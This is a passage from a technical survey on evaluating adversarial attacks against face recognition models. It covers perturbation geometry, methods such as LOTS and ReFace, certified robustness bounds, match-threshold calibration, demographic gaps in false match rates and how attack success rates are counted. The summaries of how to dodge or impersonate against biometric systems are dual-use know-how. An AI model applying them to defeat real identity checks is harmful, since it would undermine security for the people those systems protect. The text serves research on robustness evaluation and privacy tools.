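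Cosine distances, 1 − cos θ, can't be added this way because they don't obey the triangle inequality. In the example, the clean image is at a cosine distance of 0.40 from the reference, and the 19.4-degree shift is a cosine distance of only 0.057. Adding them gives 0.457, well below the limit of 0.70, even though this shift can reach the limit. Unsquared Euclidean distances can be added, but they give a looser bound than angles do. In the example, they give a minimum shift of 0.289, which corresponds to 16.6 degrees instead of 19.4.

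The same geometry helps explain why impersonation needed a smaller median perturbation than dodging on 14 of the 15 models in the benchmark's white-box tests with the Carlini and Wagner attack. This is surprising because Yang and colleagues describe impersonation as harder. Against ArcFace, the medians were 0.64 for impersonation and 0.79 for dodging. Two strangers with a cosine of 0.05 are 87.1 degrees apart, so reaching a threshold of 0.3 takes a shift of only 14.6 degrees, less than the 19.4 needed to break the genuine match. The impersonator has to move in one particular direction, which is hard without access to the model but easy with it. The benchmark's thresholds are fairly loose, and a stricter one would increase the perturbation needed for impersonation and reduce the one needed for dodging. This is probably not the whole explanation, because FaceNet, the one exception, has a high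 cosine threshold, but AM-IR has an even higher one and follows the general pattern.

### Steering towards a target or away from the original

Some attacks, such as Rozsa and colleagues' LOTS, move a photograph's embedding towards a chosen point. LOTS starts with the attacker's photograph x and a target embedding t, and computes how each pixel would have to change to reduce ½||t − f(x)||², where f(x) is the photograph's current embedding. It then changes the image in that direction, moving no pixel value by more than one step, and repeats the process until the distance to t falls below the system's match threshold.

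The team tried this with twelve photographs of celebrities, six of whom were in the VGG Face dataset used to train the network. It altered each one to impersonate every other person in the dataset, about 2,600 targets in all, and used the average embedding of up to 50 photographs of the target as t. Against systems that compared embeddings, the attacks reached all their targets. On the system that used cosine distance, the six celebrities from outside the dataset each had an average PASS between 0.989 and 0.996, so the altered photographs were structurally very close to the originals. Photographs of Hugh Laurie needed more visible changes than those of Halle Berry or Ewan McGregor, probably because his face is further from the average.

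LOTS stops as soon as the threshold is met, so the final similarity to the target reflects the evaluator's threshold and shows little about how close the attack could have come. The informative result is the PASS, or another measure of how much the image changed.

*ReFace* (Hussain, Huster and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to produce a perturbation for a face in a single pass, within an L∞ budget of 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 7.7 steps out of 255. Training rewards a large cosine distance between the embeddings of the altered image and its clean version, penalises a high LPIPS, and uses no reference photograph. With an unlimited budget, the best solution would turn the embedding by 180 degrees. The score with any reference would then change sign, so a genuine pair at 0.6 would end at −0.6.

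In the tests, the perturbed images came close to this. The team measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random genuine pair scores higher than a random impostor pair. For one recognition model it fell from 0.99 to 0.03, where random scores would give 0.5. Almost every genuine pair scored below the typical impostor pair. The extra distance doesn't help someone trying to avoid recognition by that model, because scores of 0.05 and −0.5 both fail to match. It may help when the perturbation has to work on other models, where the shift is smaller. The same perturbations gave an area of 0.59 on a model with the same architecture but a different training loss, and 0.87 on one with a different architecture. The embedding shift therefore depends on both the perturbation and the model.

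### Ordinary photographs and random noise

An evaluator can judge whether a shift of 20 degrees is large by comparing it with the differences between ordinary photographs of one person. *Data Synthesis with Diverse Styles for Face Recognition via 3DMM-Guided Diffusion* (2025) uses the average cosine between images of the same person, the intra-class similarity, to check whether synthetic faces keep their identity. An evaluator can compute the same figure for unaltered photographs on the model under test. If it is 0.6, two photographs of a person are typically 53 degrees apart, so the 19.4-degree shift that broke the match in the earlier example is well within everyday variation and wouldn't look unusual to anyone monitoring the embeddings. A shift of 85 degrees would look unusual, because it makes the photograph as different from the original as a photograph of a stranger would be.

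Natural variation between photographs of the same person also affects impersonation. Wang and colleagues' 2024 paper distinguishes attackers who have the enrolled photograph from those who have only another photograph of the same person. Suppose an attacker gets within 15 degrees of the photograph they have, and that photograph has a cosine of 0.6 with the enrolled one. By the angle bound, the attacker's score against the enrolled photograph lies between 0.37 and 0.79, so it always passes a threshold of 0.3. If the two photographs have a cosine of only 0.4, the range is 0.15 to 0.62, and the attack may fail.

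The shift can also be compared with the shift caused by random noise of the same size in pixel space. This separates the effect of the attacker's chosen direction from the effect of disturbing the pixels at all. Neural networks are fairly insensitive to random noise, so Dong and colleagues couldn't rely on adding noise to a face to find a successful starting point for their search.

*Envisage* (2026), which presents a tool for previewing the results of nose surgery, added noise of five strengths inside a masked area of 51 face images and measured how far ArcFace's embedding moved. The median was 0.000006 per unit of L2 pixel change. The perturbation of 0.79 that dodged ArcFace in the RobFR benchmark has a plain L2 norm of about 153 on a 112-by-112 image, so random noise of that size would move the embedding by about 0.001. To lower a match's cosine from 0.6 to ArcFace's threshold, an attack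 must rotate the embedding by at least 20 degrees, a cosine drop of about 0.06 from the original. On these figures, an attack is at least 60 times as effective as random noise of the same size. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different images and the noise covered only part of the face.

*Envisage* also multiplies the 95th percentile of its measurements by a pixel change of 10,000 and treats the result, 0.12, as an upper bound on the embedding shift. This may be a reasonable estimate for edits that resemble random noise, but it does not bound what an attacker could do, for the reason just given.

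### Guaranteed limits on the shift

A true upper bound has to cover every possible perturbation of a given size, including the worst. Mathematicians express this with a Lipschitz constant L, the smallest number for which

||f(x′) − f(x)|| ≤ L ||x′ − x||

for all pairs of images. With a known L, an evaluator can turn the angle bound into a guarantee about pixels. In the running example, the shift of 19.4 degrees is a Euclidean distance of 0.337 between embeddings. No perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.337/L can break the match. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks built to have a small L, points out that one ordinary run of the network provides the margin needed for this calculation.

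The guarantee is half as large for a search through many enrolled photographs. *RetrievalGuard* (2022) subtracts the distance to the nearest right image from the distance to the nearest wrong one and divides the result by 2L, because a perturbation can move the embedding away from the right image and towards the wrong one at the same time.

These guarantees can be small in practice. If L is 1 and pixels run from 0 to 1, a norm of 0.337 spread over 37,632 numbers is an average change of about 0.44 steps out of 255. Attacks on the undefended models in RobFR typically needed between 0.39 and 0.85 steps, so the guarantee mostly covers perturbations that would probably have failed anyway. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, proved guarantees of this type for comparing people the model has never seen. They found that ordinary face recognition training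 leads to very small guaranteed limits, and proposed a different training method to enlarge them. For a network not designed for such guarantees, L itself is hard to find. Zhang and Sun note that computing it exactly is generally intractable for networks with two or more layers, and that approximating it often takes minutes per image.

Another method adds random noise deliberately. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average a network's embeddings over many noisy copies of an image. Let S be the average cosine between the noisy copies and the clean image, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and σ the strength of the noise. For any perturbation with an L2 norm up to ε, the cosine between the averaged embedding of the attacked image and the original embedding of the clean image is at least

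2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If noisy copies have an average cosine of 0.90 with the original, then S is 0.95. For an ε half as large as σ, the guaranteed cosine is about 0.75.

A guaranteed cosine of 0.75 still allows a shift of 41 degrees, and keeping the match in the running example requires a guaranteed cosine of at least 0.943. Xia and colleagues tested their method on general image encoders such as CLIP, not on face recognition models, whose thresholds would determine whether such a guarantee was useful.

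All these guarantees apply only to small changes. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) found that the certified model of Paik and colleagues was vulnerable to attacks that used newly generated faces instead of slightly altered photographs. This doesn't contradict the certificate, because the generated faces fall outside its limits.

### Invisible attacks, ruined images and replaced faces

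Suppose three altered versions of a photograph each have an embedding with a cosine similarity of 0.05 to the original's, a shift of 87 degrees that would stop the system from matching the person. The first has noise that nobody can see, the second is so blurred that no face is recognisable, and the third shows another person's face, swapped in with an image editor. Only the first is an adversarial perturbation in the usual sense. The system is right not to match the other two.

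Image measures distinguish the first version from the other two, which have a much larger L2 norm and LPIPS, but they are less useful for distinguishing a ruined face from a replaced one. A well-made swap can keep the background, lighting and hair, and so score better on SSIM than a heavily blurred image. The starting images in Dong and colleagues' attacks are extreme cases, since random noise already succeeds perfectly at dodging and the target person's own photograph already succeeds perfectly at impersonation. If an impersonation attack stops after too few queries, the image still looks partly like the target, and the model may be right to accept it.

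Human observers can answer two questions that these measures leave open. The first is whether the change is visible. In a forced-choice test, observers see the clean and altered images in random order and pick the altered one. Guessing averages 50% correct, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points over 100 independent trials, so a score of 52% is consistent with an invisible change, but 70% is not. A related test checks the image measures themselves. Observers see a reference image and two variants and choose the variant more similar to the reference, and the evaluator counts how often that variant also scores as more similar on a given measure.

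The second question is whether the altered photograph still shows the same person. Observers need to compare it with a different photograph of that person, as the recognition system does, because even a changed face may look familiar next to its original if the hair and background match. This test matters most for privacy tools that alter make-up or facial features, because those changes are meant to be visible and the answer to the first question is obvious.

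Much of the attack literature uses a pixel budget in place of both tests. Wang and colleagues (2024) define their budget as small enough to escape human inspection, and Dong and colleagues judge from example pictures that 2,000 queries are enough for an indistinguishable image. Rozsa and colleagues count an attack as a failure if it takes more than 500 steps, because in their experience the changes are highly visible by then. These judgements are plausible when pixels change by one or two levels out of 255. At 8 levels, the arrangement of the changes matters a lot, as the brightened and grainy photographs showed, and the budget alone is weak evidence that nobody would notice them.

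## Setting the match threshold

In the running example, a dodging attack had to lower a genuine pair's cosine similarity from 0.6 to a match threshold of 0.3. An attack that lowered it to 0.25 would succeed at that threshold but fail at a threshold of 0.2. An impersonation attack that raised a stranger's score to 0.25 would fail at 0.3 but succeed at 0.2. An evaluator therefore has to set the threshold before counting successes, usually by choosing a false match rate (FMR) and finding the score that produces it.

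The FMR also makes scores from different systems comparable, since each network has its own similarity scale. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a slide presentation on the state of the field, compares algorithms on two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Idemia's 2024 algorithm gave the pair a score of 6,803.72, and Paravision's 2025 algorithm gave it 0.4118. Both are strong matches, because with either algorithm fewer than one impostor pair in two million scores that high. NEC's 2014 algorithm gave the pair 0.562, a larger number than Paravision's, but one impostor pair in 500 scores that high, and the algorithm failed to match the photographs.

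### Calibrating on impostor pairs

Calibration means measuring how strangers score on the system under test and setting the threshold accordingly. It takes four steps:

1. Collect photographs with identity labels, one per person, of people who do not appear in the attack test.
2. Run each photograph through the same detector, alignment, crop and network that will score the attacked images.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair. Each photograph shows a different person, so every pair is an impostor pair.
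4. Choose an FMR and find the score that this share of the pairs reaches. For an FMR of 1%, it is the 99th percentile of the impostor scores. Publish the threshold together with the FMR, the number of people and the front end.

Suppose an evaluator has one photograph each of five people, A to E. They form ten pairs:

| Pair | A–B | A–C | C–D | B–E | A–D | B–C | D–E | A–E | C–E | B–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
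| Cosine | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.11 |

For an FMR of 10%, exactly one of the ten pairs should match, so the threshold must be above 0.18 and no higher than 0.31. Statistical software usually interpolates between these two scores, and a common rule gives 0.193. An impersonation attack that reaches 0.25 would succeed at a threshold of 0.193 and fail at 0.31, although both thresholds have a measured FMR of 10%. With thousands of pairs, the gaps between neighbouring scores are tiny at an FMR of 10% but larger at very low FMRs, where only a few pairs score above the threshold.

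The calibration photographs should resemble the test photographs, because the scores a network gives to pairs of strangers differ between collections. When Parlayıcı and colleagues calibrated a ResNet-50 network to an FMR of 1% on aligned faces, the threshold was 0.146 on FFHQ (portraits from Flickr), 0.165 on CelebA-HQ (celebrities) and 0.186 on LADN (make-up photographs). Grother shows that the FMR at a fixed threshold also rises as heads turn to the side, and that two strangers can get a high score when one image has very low resolution.

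Identity labels need checking before the threshold is calibrated to a very low FMR. Grother names three causes of very high scores between supposedly different people: twins, siblings, and records that list one person under two identities. One mislabelled pair among 100,000 hardly affects the threshold for an FMR of 1%, which depends on the top 1,000 scores, but it would determine the threshold for an FMR of one in 100,000 by itself.

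### Choosing the false match rate

Some evaluators use the equal error rate (EER) threshold, at which the FMR equals the false non-match rate (FNMR). The RobFR benchmark similarly chooses the threshold with the highest accuracy on LFW. Both methods need genuine pairs as well as impostor pairs, so the quality of the genuine photographs affects the result. Replacing sharp photographs with blurry ones lowers the genuine scores and the EER threshold, so strangers match more easily. Neither method suits an operator who considers a false match much worse than a false rejection.

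Choosing the FMR directly avoids this problem. Privacy papers mostly use 1%. Kim and colleagues list earlier impersonation attacks, most of them measured at 0.1%, which they consider a medium-security setting. For high security they use one in a million, following the default in the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), NIST's continuing test of algorithms that developers submit. More than 350 algorithms have entered FRTE's one-to-one track, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Iris ID's algorithm, which ranked 112th on photographs taken at borders, had an FNMR of 1.08% at the default setting. Apple also claims an FMR of about one in a million for Face ID, which unlocks its phones.

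A strict threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier. Kim and colleagues reran an earlier attack that reconstructs an enrolled person's face from 100 similarity scores. The reconstructed faces had an average cosine similarity of 0.33 to the target person, and only about 0.2% passed a threshold set for a false match rate of one in a million. Their improved attack passed such thresholds between 33% and 89% of the time, depending on the network.

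Dodging success, by contrast, rises as the FMR gets stricter. Parlayıcı and colleagues scored one set of photographs altered with MI-FGSM, a standard attack, and dodging succeeded for 43.5% of them at an FMR of 10%, 52.3% at 5% and 74.7% at 1%. A strict FMR therefore makes a privacy tool look more effective. Someone searching for a person may accept many false matches and sort through them by hand, so the tool also has to work at a loose FMR.

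### How many pairs a threshold needs

If the true FMR is p and the pairs are independent, the chance of seeing no false match in n pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%, so a test of 300 impostor pairs with no false matches is still just compatible with an FMR of 1%. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested Amazon's Rekognition on 300 impostor pairs, and none scored above 10 out of 100. The measured FMR was therefore 0% at every threshold from 10 to 90, but their upper limit for the true rate was 1.22%. This is higher than 1% because they used a slightly more cautious formula.

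Finding no false matches in about 3/p pairs generally supports the claim that the FMR is no higher than p. Estimating the rate with reasonable precision takes many more pairs. With about 100 false matches, the standard error is roughly a tenth of the estimate.

| FMR | Pairs needed if none match falsely | Pairs needed for about 100 false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
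| 0.003% | 100,000 | 3.3 million |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 3 million | 100 million |

Comparing every photograph in a set of n with every other one gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 500 photographs make 124,750 pairs and about 14,000 make 100 million. These pairs are not independent, since each of the 500 photographs appears in 499 of them. In the example with five people, person A appears in both of the highest-scoring pairs. Removing A's photograph leaves six pairs and reduces the highest score from 0.31 to 0.12, which lowers the threshold.

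Parlayıcı and colleagues measured an FMR of 4.58% for the IRSE50 network at a threshold of 0.241, using whole photographs of 500 celebrities. They estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means redrawing 500 people at random with replacement many times and recalculating the rate each time. The 95% interval ran from 3.94% to 5.25%. If the 124,750 pairs had been independent, it would have run from about 4.46% to 4.70%, less than a fifth as wide. The bootstrapped interval is about as wide as 3,900 independent pairs would give.

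Bootstrapping people also pushes the estimated threshold up unless the evaluator removes pairs made of a photograph and its own copy. These pairs have a cosine of 1, and they appear because a random redraw usually includes some people more than once. With 500 people, each redraw contains about 250 of them, while an FMR of 1% corresponds to only 1,247 pairs above the threshold.

Five hundred photographs are enough to set a usable threshold at an FMR of 1%, but not at much stricter rates. At an FMR of one in a million, the expected number of false matches among the 124,750 pairs they form is only 0.12, so the data contain almost no information about where the threshold should be.

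### Four thresholds that papers copy

Many papers skip calibration and take their thresholds from earlier work. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that ten of the thirteen privacy methods they surveyed used the same four cosine thresholds, supposedly set for an FMR of 1%, including 0.241 for IRSE50.

The earliest copy of these thresholds with a known date is from July 2021, in the code of Adv-Makeup, an attack that adds eye make-up to a face. The code gives three thresholds for each network, for false match rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and later papers use the 1% threshold. AMT-GAN, which transfers make-up from one photograph to another, included the same numbers in April 2022, and other projects were still copying them to six decimal places in 2025. None of these papers explains where the numbers came from.

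To check the copied thresholds, Parlayıcı and colleagues calibrated the four networks on 500 unaltered FFHQ portraits, once with whole photographs shrunk to the network's input size and once with aligned face crops. The table shows the thresholds they found for an FMR of 1% and the actual FMR of each copied threshold.

| Network | Copied threshold | Calibrated, aligned | Calibrated, whole | FMR of copied threshold, aligned | FMR of copied threshold, whole |
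|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.41% | 2.32% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.82% | 3.67% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.04% | 2.38% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.79% | 5.36% |

The copied thresholds accept 0.8–2.0% of impostor pairs on aligned crops and 2.3–5.4% on whole photographs, where shared backgrounds and framing raise the scores of impostor pairs. Adv-Makeup tested on already aligned faces, which fits the conclusion that the thresholds were meant for aligned images. Most later papers applied them to whole or loosely cropped photographs. This explanation fits MobileFace well but FaceNet hardly at all, because FaceNet's copied threshold accepts about twice the intended share of impostor pairs on both aligned crops and whole photographs.

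FFHQ has no identity labels, so a few of the supposed impostor pairs might show the same person. The team therefore repeated the test on CelebA-HQ with 500 labelled celebrities. The copied thresholds accepted 0.5–2.0% of impostor pairs as matches on aligned crops and 1.5–8.9% on whole photographs. The 95% intervals for aligned crops and whole photographs overlapped only for FaceNet.

Newly set thresholds cause the same problem if the evaluator calibrates them on a different kind of image from the one being tested. Parlayıcı and colleagues set thresholds for three newer networks at an FMR of 1% on aligned 112-by-112 crops, then applied them to other inputs. The FMR was 0.97% to 1.11% on other aligned crops and 1.34% to 2.68% on whole photographs. It was highest, at 2.56% to 8.86%, on unaligned crops taken from the face detector's bounding box, which the team had expected to fall between the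 other two. Four of the thirteen surveyed methods use such crops.

Two papers' results may not be comparable even if both state their threshold and FMR. The papers on DiffAM, which adds make-up with a diffusion model, and Adv-CPG, which generates altered portraits, both test AMT-GAN on CelebA-HQ with the four copied thresholds. One reports a 77.0% success rate against IRSE50 and the other reports 53.3%, and neither documents the choice that caused the difference.

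### Why a low threshold distorts dodging and impersonation differently

Suppose an altered whole photograph has a cosine of 0.27 with the reference on IRSE50. It matches the reference at the copied threshold of 0.241 but not at the calibrated threshold of 0.311. If the photograph is meant to dodge recognition, the attack fails at the copied threshold and succeeds at the calibrated one, and the reverse is true for impersonation. A threshold that is too low therefore understates dodging success and overstates impersonation success.

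Parlayıcı and colleagues measured the effect on impersonation by running the released code of AMT-GAN and DiffAM and scoring the same images twice. Calibrated thresholds cut the average success rate by more than half, from 30.2% to 14.1% for AMT-GAN and from 31.6% to 14.7% for DiffAM.

These results come from reproductions, so we cannot use them to determine what the published results would be after correction. DiffAM's paper reports an average of 75.79%, more than twice the team's 31.6%. The team's scoring seems sound, since DiffAM's own scoring code gave 30.8% on the same images, so the difference must come from how the images were generated. The paper averages over five make-up styles while the released code uses one by default, but running all five closed only 15% of the gap. If the original images scored well above both thresholds, a correction would remove far fewer successes than it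 did in the reproduction.

### One threshold, different people

An FMR is an average over impostor pairs, and one threshold can produce very different rates for different groups. In *FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall FMR of 0.003%. It then measures the FMR separately for pairs of people within each of 50 groups, which combine five regions of birth, five age groups and both sexes. The photographs are good frontal portraits, so bad photography does not cause the differences.

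Grother gives figures for an algorithm that Innovatrics submitted in March 2023, all at the same threshold:

| Group | FMR |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20–35 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 |

The false match rate for the Nigerian women is more than 200 times that for the Polish men and about 460 times the nominal rate. Even the Polish men's rate is about twice the nominal rate, presumably because the overall figure includes pairs of people who differ in age, sex and region, and such pairs rarely match. For pairs of men aged 20–35 from different parts of the world, many of the rates on Grother's chart are one in a million, the lowest value it shows.

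The differences arise because an algorithm's scores for pairs of strangers are higher in some groups than in others. NIST says this can happen when the training data contain too few people from a group. Consistent with this, Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low FMRs on Chinese faces. In 2019, a NIST study of 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people had already found higher FMRs for women, for East Asians and Africans, and for the old and the very young. The size of the differences varied a lot between algorithms.

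The choice of attackers and targets can therefore affect the success rate of an attack test as much as the attack does. If both are Nigerian women over 65, the Innovatrics algorithm will match about 1.4% of the pairs using unaltered images. An evaluator who calibrates the threshold on randomly chosen strangers and then gives each attacker a target of the same sex, age and origin will get more matches than the nominal FMR suggests, even without an attack.

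Grother recommends avoiding algorithms with large differences between groups and raising the threshold to control false matches, but a higher threshold also makes dodging look easier. An evaluator could calibrate the threshold separately for each group, but with 500 people in each of NIST's 50 groups, this would take 25,000 people. An easier option is to keep one threshold and report the FMR and the attack's success rate for each group.

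Genuine scores also differ between groups, but mostly for photographic reasons. NIST cites underexposed photographs of dark-skinned people and cameras at the wrong height for very tall or short people. These people may fail to match their own enrolled photographs even without a perturbation, which would inflate their group's measured dodging rate.

The chance of a false match also varies within a group. Apple warns that a false match with Face ID is more likely for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. Twins, triplets and other multiples made up 3.2% of US births in 2022, according to Grother, so the upper tail of impostor similarity scores will differ between a calibration set that includes whole families and one made up of unrelated people.

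### Finding a threshold without labels or during training

*How Far is Too Far?* (Viotto, Samonek et al., 2026) proposes a way to set the threshold without identity labels, which are expensive. If a collection contains many genuine and many impostor pairs, a histogram of the distances between embeddings usually has two humps, one for each kind of pair. The method fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the histogram and puts the threshold at the lowest point between the humps. On LFW, this gave a Euclidean distance threshold of 1.28, compared with 1.20 from the EER method, which uses labels. Both thresholds classified 86% of the test pairs correctly.

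The two thresholds are equally accurate but can give different results in an attack test. They correspond to cosines of about 0.18 and 0.28, so an attack that reaches 0.23 would succeed under one and fail under the other. The gap was much wider on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where distance thresholds of 0.43 and 1.14 were both 99% accurate. Few ordinary pairs have distances between those two values, but an attacker can easily create a pair that does.

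The method also cannot target a particular FMR. One version recalculates the threshold after every 64 new comparisons, using the latest 1,024. This helped when conditions changed, such as when a network that compared parked cars was used in a new car park. In a security test, however, the calculation would include attacked images, which could shift the threshold used to judge them. An evaluator who uses this method should fit the threshold on unaltered images and keep it fixed.

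Li, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *UniTSFace*, try to make one threshold fit everybody by learning it during training. For a single threshold t to work perfectly, every genuine pair must score at least t and every impostor pair must score below it. Their training loss for a photograph is

log(1 + exp(b − γs₊)) + Σ log(1 + exp(γs₋ − b)), with b = γt

where s₊ is the score of a genuine pair, the sum runs over the scores s₋ of impostor pairs, and γ is a scaling factor of 64. A genuine pair that scores 0.1 below t adds about 6.4 to the loss, and one that scores 0.1 above it adds less than 0.002. Training adjusts b along with the network, so the threshold and the embeddings develop together. A related loss allows each person a separate threshold, which is easier to satisfy but doesn't give a system one cutoff for everyone.

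The learned threshold still needs calibration, because only a test on impostor pairs can show how many strangers the finished system will accept. Li and colleagues derive the threshold's value for a perfectly trained network, in which all genuine pairs score 1 and all impostor pairs score −1. With N people, it is very nearly ln(N − 1)/(2γ), or about 0.11 for a million people and 0.07 for ten thousand. No real network can achieve these scores, because three or more embeddings cannot all point in opposite directions, but the formula shows that the learned threshold depends on how many impostor pairs the loss contains for each genuine one.

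## Counting successful impersonation and dodging

Once the match threshold is fixed, each attacked photograph either matches its reference or doesn't, and the attack success rate (ASR) is a simple proportion. Two evaluators can still get different rates from the same scores if they count different photographs.

Let f be the evaluated model, x′ an attacked photograph, τ the cosine threshold, t a photograph of the target person and r another photograph of the person in x′. With N attacked photographs:

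- Impersonation ASR = (number with cos(f(x′), f(t)) ≥ τ) / N
- Dodging ASR = (number with cos(f(x′), f(r)) < τ) / N

The dodging formula in *MASQUE* (Kwon and Zhang, 2025), a paper on a privacy tool that adds make-up to photographs, is printed with the inequality reversed, so it counts the photographs that still match. This must be a misprint, because the paper reports a rate of about 12% for unaltered photographs, which is plausible as the share of genuine pairs that fail to match but far too low as the share that match.

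### Ten photographs, several success rates

Suppose an evaluator alters one photograph of each of ten people to impersonate ten targets. The table below gives invented values for each photograph's cosine similarity to the person's enrolled photograph and to the target's photograph, before and after the attack. The face detector finds no face in the altered version of photograph 8.

| Photograph | Owner, before | Owner, after | Target, before | Target, after |
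|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.34 | −0.04 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.44 | no face | −0.02 | no face |
| 9 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

If an undetected face counts as a non-match, a threshold of 0.30 gives five dodging successes (photographs 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9) and five impersonation successes (1, 2, 4, 7 and 10), so both rates are 50%. At a threshold of 0.20, dodging falls to 30% and impersonation rises to 70%. At 0.40, dodging rises to 80% and impersonation falls to 20%.

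Two of the successes at 0.30 owe nothing to the attack. Photograph 9 already failed to match its owner, and photograph 7 already matched the target. The evaluator can keep such photographs in the count or leave them out, and has the same choice for the undetected face:

| Photographs counted, at a threshold of 0.30 | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 5 of 10 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
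| Without the undetected face | 4 of 9 (44%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| Without the pair that was already wrong | 4 of 9 (44%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Without either | 3 of 8 (38%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |

The ASR formula in Yang and colleagues' RobFR benchmark divides by all pairs, so pairs that the model already got wrong before the attack count as successes. This has little effect for a model that is 99.5% accurate on the test pairs, but a large effect for a weak model or difficult photographs. Leaving those pairs out isolates the effect of the attack, but the excluded pairs then vary with the model and the threshold.

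The choice of denominator also affects ASR in transfer tests. Khedr and colleagues tested other models only on images that had already fooled the surrogate model. If an attack fools the surrogate 60% of the time and half of those images also fool a second model, the second model's ASR is 50% by this method but 30% when computed over all the images. The difference is small in their tests because every attack fooled the surrogate at least 94% of the time.

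How to count an undetected face depends on the system. It can fairly count as a success for a privacy tool used against a search engine, but at a border gate it may only bring an officer over. It never counts as a successful impersonation. When detection fails, some software passes the whole image to the network, and the resulting score looks like any other. Parlayıcı and colleagues checked that this never happened in one of their tests. It is safest to report the number of undetected faces separately, for both the clean and altered photographs, and to give the ASR with and without them.

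### What happens without an attack

The baseline for impersonation is the share of unaltered photographs that already match the target. In a random sample of strangers, this share is the false match rate (FMR), so an impersonation ASR of 5% is no better than the baseline if the threshold already lets 5% of strangers match.

The actual baseline can be well above the nominal FMR. Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) set the threshold for an FMR of 1% when testing *Adv-TGD*, an impersonation attack that edits faces with a diffusion model. Their unaltered photographs matched the target in 4.31% of pairs on average, with rates from 0.8% to 13.6% depending on the network and the photograph collection. One likely cause is that each collection had only five target people, each paired with 200 source photographs, so a target who resembles many of the sources raises the match rate across 200 pairs. A 4.31%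 baseline accounts for little of the attack's average ASR of 85.9%, but it would account for much of a weak attack's 10%.

Reported rates can be checked against their denominator. In the same results table, each collection has 1,000 pairs, so every rate should be a multiple of 0.1%. All of the new attack's rates are, but many of the competing attacks' rates (such as 42.26%) and one of the clean rates (5.61%) are not. Those figures probably come from other tests or from averaging several runs, so the attacks may not have been tested on the same pairs.

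Repeated attempts also raise the baseline success rate. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) studies images meant to match many people and compares them with a "zero-effort impostor", who submits Q random faces from a public collection. This impostor's success rate is at most about Q times the FMR. With an FMR of 1% and 30 attempts, that is at most about 30%, and about 26% if the attempts are independent. Earlier master face attacks did no better than the zero-effort impostor under the paper's threat model.

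For dodging, the baseline is the false non-match rate (FNMR) for unaltered photographs. Kwon and Zhang tested photographs of 100 people from each of two collections, CelebA-HQ and VGG-Face2-HQ, on four networks, and found an average baseline of 12.38%. The rate rose to 18.88% for photographs altered with the impersonation version of CLIP2Protect, an earlier make-up tool, so the tool accounts for only about 6.5 percentage points.

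The results differed greatly between the collections, which the average does not show. The dodging version of CLIP2Protect raised the failure rate from 6% to 45% on CelebA-HQ but only from 19% to 23% on VGG-Face2-HQ. The 23% alone overstates the tool's effect, because most of those photographs would have failed to match without it.

The formula (ASR − b) / (1 − b) removes the baseline b from an ASR. In the ten-photograph example, it gives (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.9 ≈ 44% for dodging, the same result as leaving out photograph 9. The formula assumes that the attack never corrects a pair that the system already got wrong, which an evaluator can check from the individual scores.

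Similar attack success rates can mean very different things. In *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) tested the entrants' recognition systems on data that included 11,000 genuine pairs. Under an attack called PI-FGSM, dodging succeeded 40.63% of the time against the winning system and 41.15% against the last-placed one. On clean images, the winner's equal error rate was 4.11% and the other system's was 39.24%. If the organisers scored the attacks at about the thresholds that gave these equal error rates, the attack greatly increased the winner's errors but barely changed those of the last-placed system, which already rejected about 39% of genuine pairs without it.

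Some evaluators define success relative to a baseline. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) tests radio interference with cameras on 50 people. It counts the attack as successful for a person if their FNMR is higher with interference than without, however small the increase. Even if the interference did nothing, chance differences between video frames could raise the FNMR for up to half of the people, and the attack would count as successful for them.

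### How certain a success rate is

A success rate measured on a sample needs a confidence interval. The textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%, which are common in attack research. If an attack fails on all ten photographs, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the attack could never work. The Wilson interval avoids this:

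[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

The interval runs from 0% to 28% for no successes in ten attempts, from 24% to 76% for the five successes in ten in the example, and from 47% to 53% for 500 successes in 1,000.

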